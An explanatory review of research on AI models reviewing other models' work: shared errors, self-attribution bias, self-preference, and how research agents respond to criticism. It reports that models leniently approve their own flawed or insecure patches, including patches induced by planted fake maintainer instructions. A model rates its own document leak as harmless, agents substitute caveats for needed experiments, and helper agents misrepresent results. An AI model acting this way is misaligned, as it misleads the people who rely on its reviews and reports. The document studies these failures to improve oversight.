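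James Zou, who co-organised the Agents4Science conference, said in a Stanford HAI interview (*AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*, 2026) that AI reviewers are best at finding inconsistencies that anyone can check, and weaker at judging novelty and significance. For example, one AI reviewer at the conference noticed that a paper gave the same statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table.

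The AI reviewers were less reliable when results were missing. Gemini called one paper on text generation "technically flawless", but the human expert noticed that the paper did not fully analyse its three datasets. The expert suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the positive results. The expert could not tell which without the trace.

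## Do author and reviewer models share blind spots?

An AI reviewer helps only when it is right about something the author got wrong. If a research agent treats a confounded comparison as evidence for its claim, and the reviewer does too, the paper passes with the mistake undetected. Two models make a shared error when they both accept the same false claim. How often this happens depends on how often each model is wrong and whether they tend to be wrong about the same things.

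### Calculating the rate of shared error

Suppose two models judge the same list of false claims. The first wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of them and the second a share *p*₂. If their errors were independent, both would accept a share *p*₁*p*₂. The correlation between their errors, *ρ*, measures the departure from independence. At 0, one model's mistakes give no information about the other's, and at 1 both models accept exactly the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate of shared error as

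*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

To derive this, let *E*₁ be 1 when the first model accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define *E*₂ likewise for the second. The rate of shared error is the average of *E*₁*E*₂, which equals *p*₁*p*₂ plus the covariance of *E*₁ and *E*₂. The covariance is *ρ* times the product of their standard deviations, and a 0-or-1 variable with average *p* has standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

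In this invented example, the author accepts 30% of false claims and the user can choose among three reviewers.

| Reviewer | Reviewer's error rate | Correlation with author | Shared error | Author's errors that the reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 30% | 0.36 | 16.6% | 45% |
| Different family | 30% | 0.26 | 14.5% | 52% |
| Same family, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 10.4% | 65% |

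Switching to a reviewer from a different model family prevents about two shared errors per 100 false claims, while halving the reviewer's error rate prevents about six. The benefit of a different family is also easy to lose, because a reviewer with a correlation of 0.26 and an error rate of 36% would do no better than the first reviewer in the table.

The formula describes two models that judge the same claims separately. To apply it to an author and a reviewer, we have to treat writing a claim as accepting it. We also have to count the false claims that the author considered and rejected, which the reviewer never sees. A missing control fits the formula only if we restate it as a false claim, such as "this comparison needs no further control".

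The most doubtful assumption is that reading the author's argument changes neither the reviewer's error rate nor the correlation between the reviewer's errors and the author's. Models in the *Tampered ML* tests sometimes repeated the justification given in a flawed proposal, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output. Self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to favour work that the conversation presents as its own, could add to the shared errors.

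### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 picked the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although neither company has publicly described a link between the models.

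Two models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, and also when both were accurate. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than an average pair. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added 7 points, sharing an architecture added 8, and both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added 5.

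These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often two models are wrong together. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that compares models' answers on all questions and corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82% by chance. If they match on 91%, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, their score is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. By this measure too, models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

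Some of this trend may come from faulty answer keys. If a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share a mistake. Such questions make up more of the apparent errors of more accurate models.

Goel and colleagues also found that models favour other models whose answers resemble their own. Nine models judged free-text answers without seeing the correct solutions, and all nine showed this bias even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% right, compared with 41%).

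Newer models also share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on 0.6% of pairs if their errors were independent, but on 4.8% if the correlation were 0.56. In that case, each judge would share about 60% of its errors with the other.

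When both models have error rates of 30% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, more than half of the shared error would occur by chance alone. In the example with 8% error rates, the correlation accounts for almost nine-tenths of it. For very accurate models, finding a reviewer that makes different mistakes therefore matters more relative to finding a more accurate one.

It is hard to find a reviewer that is accurate and doesn't share the author model's blind spots. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, close to the 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. A majority vote among six leading models and five small ones was right on 91.5% of pairs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5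 reached 93.3% on their own.

### Does a reviewer from another family help?

Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models within and across families, using 15 open models from five families. The models judged claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". For the family comparison, the researchers took each model's verdict from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, instead of from its written answer.

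| Type of probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Shared error, same family | Shared error, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Models from different families made less correlated errors, but the rate of shared error hardly changed, and it rose slightly with the logistic probes.

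The comparison between within-family and cross-family pairs is confounded because two of the five families contained only one model each. Those two models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, shared error was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with mass-mean probes, and 8.4% for both with logistic probes. Pairing models from different families therefore lowered shared error by about one percentage point at most. Shared error in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular author and reviewer together would be better than relying on their coming from different companies.

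When the researchers adjusted the written verdicts to accept as many claims as the mass-mean probes did, the overall rate of shared error was 13.3% for the written verdicts and 9.1% for the probes. The correlations were similar, at 0.25 and 0.28, so nearly all of the difference came from the probes' greater accuracy.

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as the claim about sixty-one and seventy-two and its opposite. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent. For example, it would miss the error if an author model and a reviewer model both wrongly attributed a gain to the method and denied that it came from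 extra tuning.

### How much is a unanimous panel worth?

An editor might ask several models to vote, hoping to avoid one reviewer's blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct.

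If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, their votes carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. More judges of the same kind would add little, because the formula can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is about 2.6 here. The six models that all suspected leakage in Varga's drone paper would be worth about two votes at this correlation.

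The panel's judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

Some of these items are ambiguous, so the panel could be marked wrong for agreeing with a large minority of the human judges. But when Kohli had the same models choose the better of two responses, a task with a fixed answer key, the nine votes were still equivalent to only 1.99 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step on the sentence task raised the correlation to 0.456. Model family again mattered little. The correlation was only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same family than for other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603.

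### When one model checks another's answer

In the studies by Gorbett and colleagues and Kohli, no model wrote the material that the others judged. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) came closer to the relationship between author and reviewer by having models check one another's answers to problems. They tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks and measured the benefit of checking as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers.

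If an author is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, then 77% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points. If the checker instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain is only 3 points.

Models gained the least when they checked their own answers and the most when a model from another family checked them. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the author model's, the more wrong answers it accepted. This seems to conflict with Gorbett and colleagues' finding that model family made little difference. But a checker that reads an answer may be swayed by reasoning that resembles its own, which can't happen when both models judge a claim presented without reasoning.

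Training models to reason made them less useful for checking their own answers and more useful for checking answers from other model families. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers. A research agent that revises its paper before submitting it may also have checked its work already. Any remaining errors are ones those checks missed, so the same model is likely to find few of them by checking again.

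The benefit also depended on the problem. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, where a solution can be much easier to check than to find, as in Sudoku. It helped less with factual questions, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the author. Confounds are probably more like factual questions, because a model that doesn't know that tuning can produce a gain won't control for tuning as an author or object to the missing control as a reviewer.

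*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six in a fresh conversation that did not reveal who had written the answer. The researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, depending on the model. At those odds, a judge that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

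When a model had to answer the question again without seeing its first attempt, it still gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79% of cases. This suggests that much of the leniency comes from a blind spot and would remain even if the model had no bias toward its own work.

Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They had the model identify a visible feature that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then look for that feature without seeing either answer. This reversed 24% of the wrong acceptances and 12% of the correct ones. A reviewer of an experiment could similarly ask which result would differ if extra tuning explained the gain, then look for that result in the paper or run an experiment to get it.

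Reviewers from other families don't always do better. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of mathematical solutions, GPT-5 caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions than in its own. All three models studied caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. The errors a strong model still makes may be hard for any reviewer to catch, whatever its family. In Dong's project, GPT-6-Astra reviewed the work of Claude agents but missed the mix-up that had put the wrong program in 384 readings. A Claude agent eventually noticed it.

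### How similar are AI reviews of the same paper?

Studies of research reviews mostly compare reviewers with one another. Kim and colleagues studied reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, pairing every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. GPT-5.4 judged that both criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, 3% of pairs from two humans and 5% of pairs from one of each. The three AI reviewers each came from a different company.

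The sixfold difference between AI and human reviewers overstates how much more the AI reviewers repeat one another, because the share of matching pairs falls as reviews get longer. If two reviews make four points each and share two, 2 of the 16 pairs of points match, or 12.5%. If they make eight points each and share four, 4 of 64 pairs match, or 6.3%, although each review still shares half its points with the other. The AI reviews averaged about four points and the human reviews about nine, so length could explain a factor of about two, which leaves a threefold difference.

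The instructions may explain some of the rest, because all three AI reviewers had the same prompt, evaluation criteria and five-item limit. Human referees often bring different expertise. A fairer test would give each AI reviewer a different task, such as checking the controls or the statistics, and compare reviews of equal length.

AI and human reviewers often looked at the same parts of a paper but objected to different things. Together, the three AI reviewers criticised the parts targeted by 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same point as only 46% of them. This matters for confounds because a reviewer could criticise a results table for lacking error bars but miss that the methods in it had different computing budgets.

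*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* also compared AI and human reviews of the same papers. The researchers generated new AI reviews for 60 ICLR 2026 submissions and used embeddings to measure how similar the reviews were. On a scale with a maximum of 1, pairs of AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.882 and pairs of human reviews averaged 0.811. The gap was 1.5 standard deviations, or 1.9 when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions. Embeddings reflect wording as well as content, so similar phrasing can raise the score even when two reviews name different faults.

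The AI reviewers' scores also correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. High scores from two AI reviewers are therefore weak evidence that human experts would like a paper.

A detector classified 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. These reviews were only slightly more similar to one another than the other reviews were. The comparison was between reviews of different papers, so it can't show whether two AI reviewers would miss the same flaw in the same paper.

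### Why combining reviewers can still help

AI reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, which reduces the benefit of pooling them but doesn't remove it. In Litvak's test, pooling different systems raised the number of planted errors found from 71 to 93 out of 100. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the flaws, with a correlation of 0.36 between their misses. By the formula for shared error, both miss 16.6% of the flaws, so adding the second reviewer raises the share found from 70% to 83%. If their misses were independent, the pair would find 91%.

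Pooling results also reveals shared blind spots. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran in OpenAIReview each found between 33.0% and 71.6% of the planted errors. If the models had missed errors independently, fewer than 1% of the errors would have been missed by all six, but 16.7% were. Some of those errors may have been invalid or very hard to find, but pooling more models of the same kind would probably leave most of them undiscovered.

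If only one of six reviewers notices that the baseline had less tuning, pooling the reviews keeps that objection, along with every false alarm, while a majority vote discards it. So Kohli's result that nine votes are worth about two doesn't mean that nine reviewers find only as many flaws as two.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model. The reviewers checked 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by the same Claude model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

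The difference could come from combining two models or from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews controls for this, and the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors. The Claude results are also less reliable because Song had no raw outputs for them. He excluded one Claude run, which was not part of this comparison, because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them.

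Song's test doesn't measure blind spots shared by author and reviewer either, because Claude wrote the texts but the errors were planted. A model may easily spot a planted error that it would never have made. It is more likely to miss the errors it does make, so a reviewer running the same model may miss those too, even if it finds most of the planted ones.

Overlap between reviewers is a poor measure of how much they share the author's blind spots. Suppose an agent's paper has ten flaws that the agent didn't notice. If two reviewers both find the same nine, they overlap completely, but they miss only one. If each reviewer finds just one flaw, and a different one, they don't overlap at all, but together they miss eight.

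To measure shared blind spots in research, testers would need flaws that agents introduced unprompted and that people confirmed independently of any AI reviewer. Each model would review the work of every model, including its own, without knowing who wrote it, as in Jin and colleagues' experiment. The testers would also have to adjust for how lenient each reviewer is and how hard each author's errors are to find. Having the reviewers also assess sound experiments by the same agents would show whether a reviewer that catches another family's confounds is better at finding them or just objects more often.

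## Is a model easier on its own work?

An AI reviewer can approve a flawed experiment because it has a blind spot or because it is lenient with its own work. A lenient reviewer might object to unequal tuning in someone else's paper but accept it in its own. Jin and colleagues hid who had written each answer, so their test mainly measured blind spots. Leniency needs a different test and may need a different remedy.

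Research systems are often exposed to both problems. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, the reviewer usually comes from the same model family as the author. The AI Scientist, for example, runs an automated reviewer over its own papers to decide which results to keep.

### The same work in two conversations

Self-attribution bias is leniency towards work that the conversation presents as the model's own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, March 2026) measured it in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In one test, each model wrote patches (code changes) to fix reported bugs, then rated how likely each patch was to be correct.

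In the baseline condition, a user supplied the patch in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the second, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. The comparison is between ratings of the same patch, so neither its quality nor its style can explain the difference.

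The bugs came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a patch works. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

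The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's earlier reply, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one reply. This means the model rated a failing patch above a passing one in about 1 of 100 pairs in a new conversation, and in 8 to 11 of 100 when the patch was in the model's own reply. It isn't clear which model these figures describe, because the paper's text names Claude Sonnet 4 but the chart caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code.

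The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding a point to every rating would leave it unchanged. It fell because the bias raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of passing ones.

Khullar and colleagues also got models to write insecure patches by adding fake maintainer instructions to the comments in code files. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after the leak was presented as its own action. The opposite change was five to ten times rarer.

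Telling a model that it, or another model, had written a patch typically moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias occurred mainly when the model had actually written the work and the work appeared in the conversation as its own reply. When the researchers put another model's patches in that position, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. On essays that the models had not written, three of the ten models became more lenient on average and seven became harsher. But some models also underrated the risk of computer actions that the researchers had scripted for them.

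Khullar and colleagues varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget on the insecure patches and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

These results suggest that planted-error benchmarks can overestimate how well a research agent checks its own draft. Most of these benchmarks give the reviewer someone else's text in a new conversation, where this bias hardly arises. An agent that scores well may do worse when it reviews its own paper in the same session it wrote it.

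### What a fresh conversation can fix

Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the work and its record into a new conversation before asking for a judgement. For a research agent, this can mean calling the same model without the session's history, which costs little. A new conversation removes the bias that comes from the old one, but it doesn't help if the model can't recognise the confound. The copied record may also include the agent's arguments for its design, and models sometimes accepted such arguments when they judged the flawed proposals in *Tampered ML*.

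Song found little benefit from a fresh session. Claude's reviews had an F1 score of 27.1% in the session that had produced the work and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that was not statistically significant. But Song had planted the errors, so Claude had not made them itself, and Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that a model's bias toward its own work should be weak in that case. The reviewer in the new session also didn't see the original request, which could have hidden some of the benefit of a fresh session.

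Neither study tested a research agent at the end of a long project. Khullar and colleagues used short conversations about code, emails and ethical questions. An agent that has spent days on a hypothesis has made many more choices that it might defend, but its earliest work may no longer be in its context.

### Preference for familiar text

A fresh conversation may not remove self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text, because the judge could respond to its own style even when nothing shows who wrote the text. Self-preference is also hard to measure, because a model's own answer may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that a simple difference in scores can reflect both bias and a real difference in quality.

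*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) summarizes research since 2024 as showing that models have a real but small preference for their own work, which varies between models and comes largely from style. In one study it cites, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced this self-preference by a third to a half. In another, which used problems with checkable answers, most of the self-preference of strong judges was justified because their own answers were right. A third used a program to decide which answers were valid and found no self-preference in four model families, though it could not rule out an effect smaller than 13 percentage points.

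Some models also give higher scores to other models from their own family. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges did this, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own text too, but two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own text down.

Zubeldia and colleagues checked whether such favouritism had distorted their benchmark. Their three judges were models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and eight of the reviewing systems used a model from one of those companies. For each of these systems, the researchers took the detection rate given by the same company's judge and subtracted the average of the rates given by the other two. Favouritism would make this difference positive, but it averaged −1.37 points in astrophysics and −0.17 in machine learning across the eight systems.

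Another check used the cases where one judge disagreed with the other two. A judge that favoured related models would often be the only one to credit their reviews with a detection. The related judge was the lone supporter in 17% of these cases in astrophysics and 24% in machine learning, below the third expected by chance.

This is good evidence that no judge favoured its own family in this task, but the task required little judgement, because the judges had a list of the planted errors and only had to look for them in the review. Deciding whether an unlisted criticism is a false alarm takes more judgement, and Zubeldia and colleagues did not run the same check on those verdicts.

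The check also can't detect a preference that all three judges share. If they all credit confident, well-organised reviews too readily, every system's score rises and the differences between judges stay near zero. Only a human check could reveal such a preference, and Zubeldia and colleagues ran one on only a single paper.

AI reviewers seem to share a preference for AI-written papers. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), reviewers built on three different models all gave higher scores to AI-written papers than to matched human ones. Two people then judged each of the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead. They preferred the human paper in 17 of their 30 judgements and the AI paper in 10. That difference could easily be chance, and choosing the pairs with the largest leads makes the AI reviewers look worse than they would on typical pairs. If the preference is real, using a reviewer model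 from a different company than the author's model would not remove it.

### One company's models checking another's code

Dong tested CrossAudit, an auditing system that requires the auditor and the author model to come from different companies. To measure the effect of this rule, Dong also ran auditors from the author model's company. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote all the programs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra audited them. For the same-company audits, Haiku audited its own scientific code, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited Haiku's short general-purpose programs. Each auditor read each program assigned to it eight times.

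| Programs and rule | Faulty flagged by Terra | Correct flagged by Terra | Claude auditor | Faulty flagged by Claude | Correct flagged by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific, whole problem described | 87.7% | 68.7% | Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 27.3% |
| Scientific, one step described | 72.8% | 36.0% | Haiku 4.5 | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| General, blocking problems only | 30.0% | 16.0% | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
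| General, any problem | 34.5% | 19.3% | Sonnet 4.6 | 59.1% | 34.0% |

On scientific code, Haiku's recall on its own programs was 46.9 points below Terra's with both task descriptions. Part of this gap exists because Haiku flagged fewer programs overall, including correct ones. A rough calculation can remove that part by assuming two normal distributions with equal spread, as for the soundness scores of proposals. If Terra had flagged only as many correct programs as Haiku did, it would have caught about 53% of the faulty ones with the first description and 52% with the second, reducing the gaps to about 12 and 26 points.

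What remains could be leniency, a blind spot or lack of skill. Haiku does seem to be a weak auditor, even of material that no model wrote. In Dong's study of data tables, it flagged 67 of 140 clean samples, and for at least 48 of those 67 it made a false claim about the file, such as a wrong row count.

On general code, the result depended on what counted as a flag. When only problems serious enough to block the program counted, Sonnet's recall was 26.4 points below Terra's, and it flagged very few correct programs. When every reported problem counted, Sonnet had the higher recall and the higher false-positive rate. Sonnet therefore reported many problems but seldom rated them as serious. Dong didn't have Sonnet audit code by an OpenAI model, so we can't tell whether it was more lenient toward a related model's code or rates all code that way. Haiku flagged about 17% of its own faulty programs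 under the blocking rule, more than Sonnet did, so it was not the most lenient auditor even though it wrote the code.

Sampling also differed. On general code, Dong's software set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero for the Claude models but could not set it for Terra. Sonnet therefore gave nearly the same verdict each time, and its recall rose by only 3 points between one reading and eight, while Terra's rose by 19. This widened the gap between them from 10 points to 26.

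So changing the auditor's company also changed the model's skill, its threshold for objecting and often its sampling. Dong acknowledges this and does not present the results as a measure of self-preference. The results can't show self-attribution bias either, because every auditor received the finished code in a separate prompt.

### A test that would separate the causes

The basic weakness of Dong's comparison is that a single model wrote all the code. A crossed design would have several models run experiments and every model review all of them. For two models, A and B, let *r*<sub>AB</sub> be the share of B's flaws that A finds, and define the other three rates in the same way. The average penalty for reviewing one's own work is

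½[(*r*<sub>AB</sub> − *r*<sub>AA</sub>) + (*r*<sub>BA</sub> − *r*<sub>BB</sub>)].

A's skill as a reviewer affects *r*<sub>AB</sub> and *r*<sub>AA</sub> equally, so it cancels out. If the flaws in B's work are harder to find, that lowers *r*<sub>AB</sub> and *r*<sub>BB</sub> equally and cancels out too. Here are some invented results.

| | A's flaws found | B's flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 50% | 70% |
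| Reviewer B | 40% | 40% |

The penalty is ½[(70 − 50) + (40 − 40)], or 10 points. A tester who had only A's experiments would see A score 50% and B score 40%, and would conclude that models review their own work better than other models do.

The test would need experiments with real, known flaws, and sound experiments by each author. Testers should give each reviewer one threshold for all authors, set so that every reviewer wrongly flags the same share of the pooled sound experiments. A model that is lenient on its own work flags fewer of its own experiments, whether flawed or sound, so setting a separate threshold for each author would cancel out the leniency the test is meant to measure.

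Each model would also review its own work twice, once in the original conversation and once in a new one. The difference between the two reviews would measure self-attribution bias. If the model were still easier on its own work in the new conversation, the cause would be blind spots or a preference for familiar text. Rewriting all the papers in one style could help separate those two causes.

No published study appears to have compared how models check their own research and each other's when the right answers are known. Lu and colleagues made this comparison, but with mathematics, logic and factual questions. The closest study of research is *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, in which three agents wrote 39 papers each and then scored all 117 from 0 to 10, with access to the code and results.

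| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

The agents gave their own papers an average of 4.5 and each other's papers an average of 4.0. Each reviewer and each author carries the same weight in both averages, so strict reviewers and weak authors can't explain the difference. Half a point is small compared with the 2.8 points between the strictest reviewer, Codex, and the most lenient, Kimi Code. A user who wants a critical review of an agent's paper would gain more from choosing a strict reviewer than from avoiding the author's own model.

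Nearly all of the half-point bonus comes from Codex. Between Claude Code and Kimi Code alone, the same calculation gives a bonus of 0.1. Both of those agents scored Claude Code's papers above Codex's, while Codex scored its own a full point higher. That gap may reflect a real difference between the papers rather than favouritism. Human checkers found results or settings that didn't match the code and outputs in 31% of Claude Code's papers, 77% of Kimi Code's and 5% of Codex's. A reviewer that gave such mismatches heavy weight would rank Codex's papers first, whoever had written them.

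The scores can't settle whether a model is easier on its own work, but the reviews might. The researchers released all 351 reviews along with their own findings, so someone could count how often each agent named the mismatches in its own papers and in the others'. The people who did the checking had access to the AI reviews, so their findings are not fully independent of them. Codex also has too few papers with mismatches to test, only two of 39 (5%).

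## Do the flaws that AI reviewers find get fixed?

An AI reviewer may point out that an agent gave its own image classifier 50 tuning runs and the baseline only 5. The agent can then give the baseline 50 runs too, or leave the experiment alone and acknowledge in the paper that the extra tuning might explain the gain. Acknowledging this makes the paper more honest, but the agent still needs the new runs to find out whether its method works.

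### Two agents and their reviewers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how agents respond to criticism. The team took a research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference and gave each question to an agent. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if refereeing it for the conference. In this design, called a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

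One question was whether a language model's personality traits correspond to directions in the space of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which would let researchers measure and combine them. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data differed from the old in a way that made the predictions much less accurate.

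Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits and a separate compute budget. It could send drafts to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished PDF and the NeurIPS review form. It could also use three outside AI reviewers, including Refine.ink and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer.

Both agents ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers with very little human help. The graders rejected both papers, giving the personality paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. Kirgis and colleagues compared the final AI review of each paper with the human review and found that the agents' own reviewers had already raised many of the same objections.

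| Paper | Human grader's objection | AI reviewer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | The five traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the "friendliest possible case" |
| Personality | Counting trait-related words is a weak and possibly circular measure | A fixed word list may measure topic rather than verbosity |
| Personality | The training data are small and poorly justified | After training on a harmless tone, finding no harmful actions is almost true by definition |
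| TabPFN | A few failed attempts don't show that no method can work | Six failed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
| TabPFN | The paper makes no original positive contribution | The result is weak and largely confirms what people already believed |
| TabPFN | The validation is insufficient | The comparison uses the agent's own versions of rival methods, not the released code |

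The circular measure is much like a confound. For example, the agent trained a model on verbose text and then counted words typical of verbose text. A higher count could mean the model had become more verbose or had just picked up the vocabulary. A measure unrelated to the training text would distinguish between these explanations. The agent also used AI models as judges, but only to corroborate some of its runs.

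### Caveats instead of new experiments

Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded to serious criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The TabPFN agent tried several warning signals computed from the model's internals. When they failed in small experiments, it wrote a paper arguing that such signals have no advantage over methods that ignore the internals. The AI reviewer objected to drawing that conclusion from those experiments, but the final paper still drew it.

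Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, wrote that it did an excellent job of stating its limitations, but he gave it the lowest possible score. The caveats described what the experiments had failed to establish, but the evidence was still missing.

After the paper scored 3 out of 10 in its first review, the personality agent ran stronger experiments that the reviewer had demanded. It then ran one decisive control, comparing its method with a rival way of steering the model, with the same training budget for both, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. Without that control, the paper would have had a confound much like unequal tuning. The agent reported the result honestly but never found a better idea. David Africa, who graded the paper, noticed that the agent replaced each idea it gave up with a narrower and duller one.

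Africa also asked for a control missing from the paper, a model fine-tuned on general instructions. This control would show how much of the structure the agent measured comes from fine-tuning of any kind. The request is not among the criticisms that Kirgis and colleagues matched to an AI review.

They attribute part of the failure to poor prioritisation. The AI reviews listed the most damaging objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents also relied too much on the most lenient reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its verdict in their final reports, although the other reviewers disagreed.

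Each agent left more than half of its model credits unspent, so lack of money does not explain the missing experiments. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Dishonesty doesn't seem to explain the missing experiments either. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the main agents had misrepresented their results. Helper agents misrepresented theirs five times, and the main agent caught every case.

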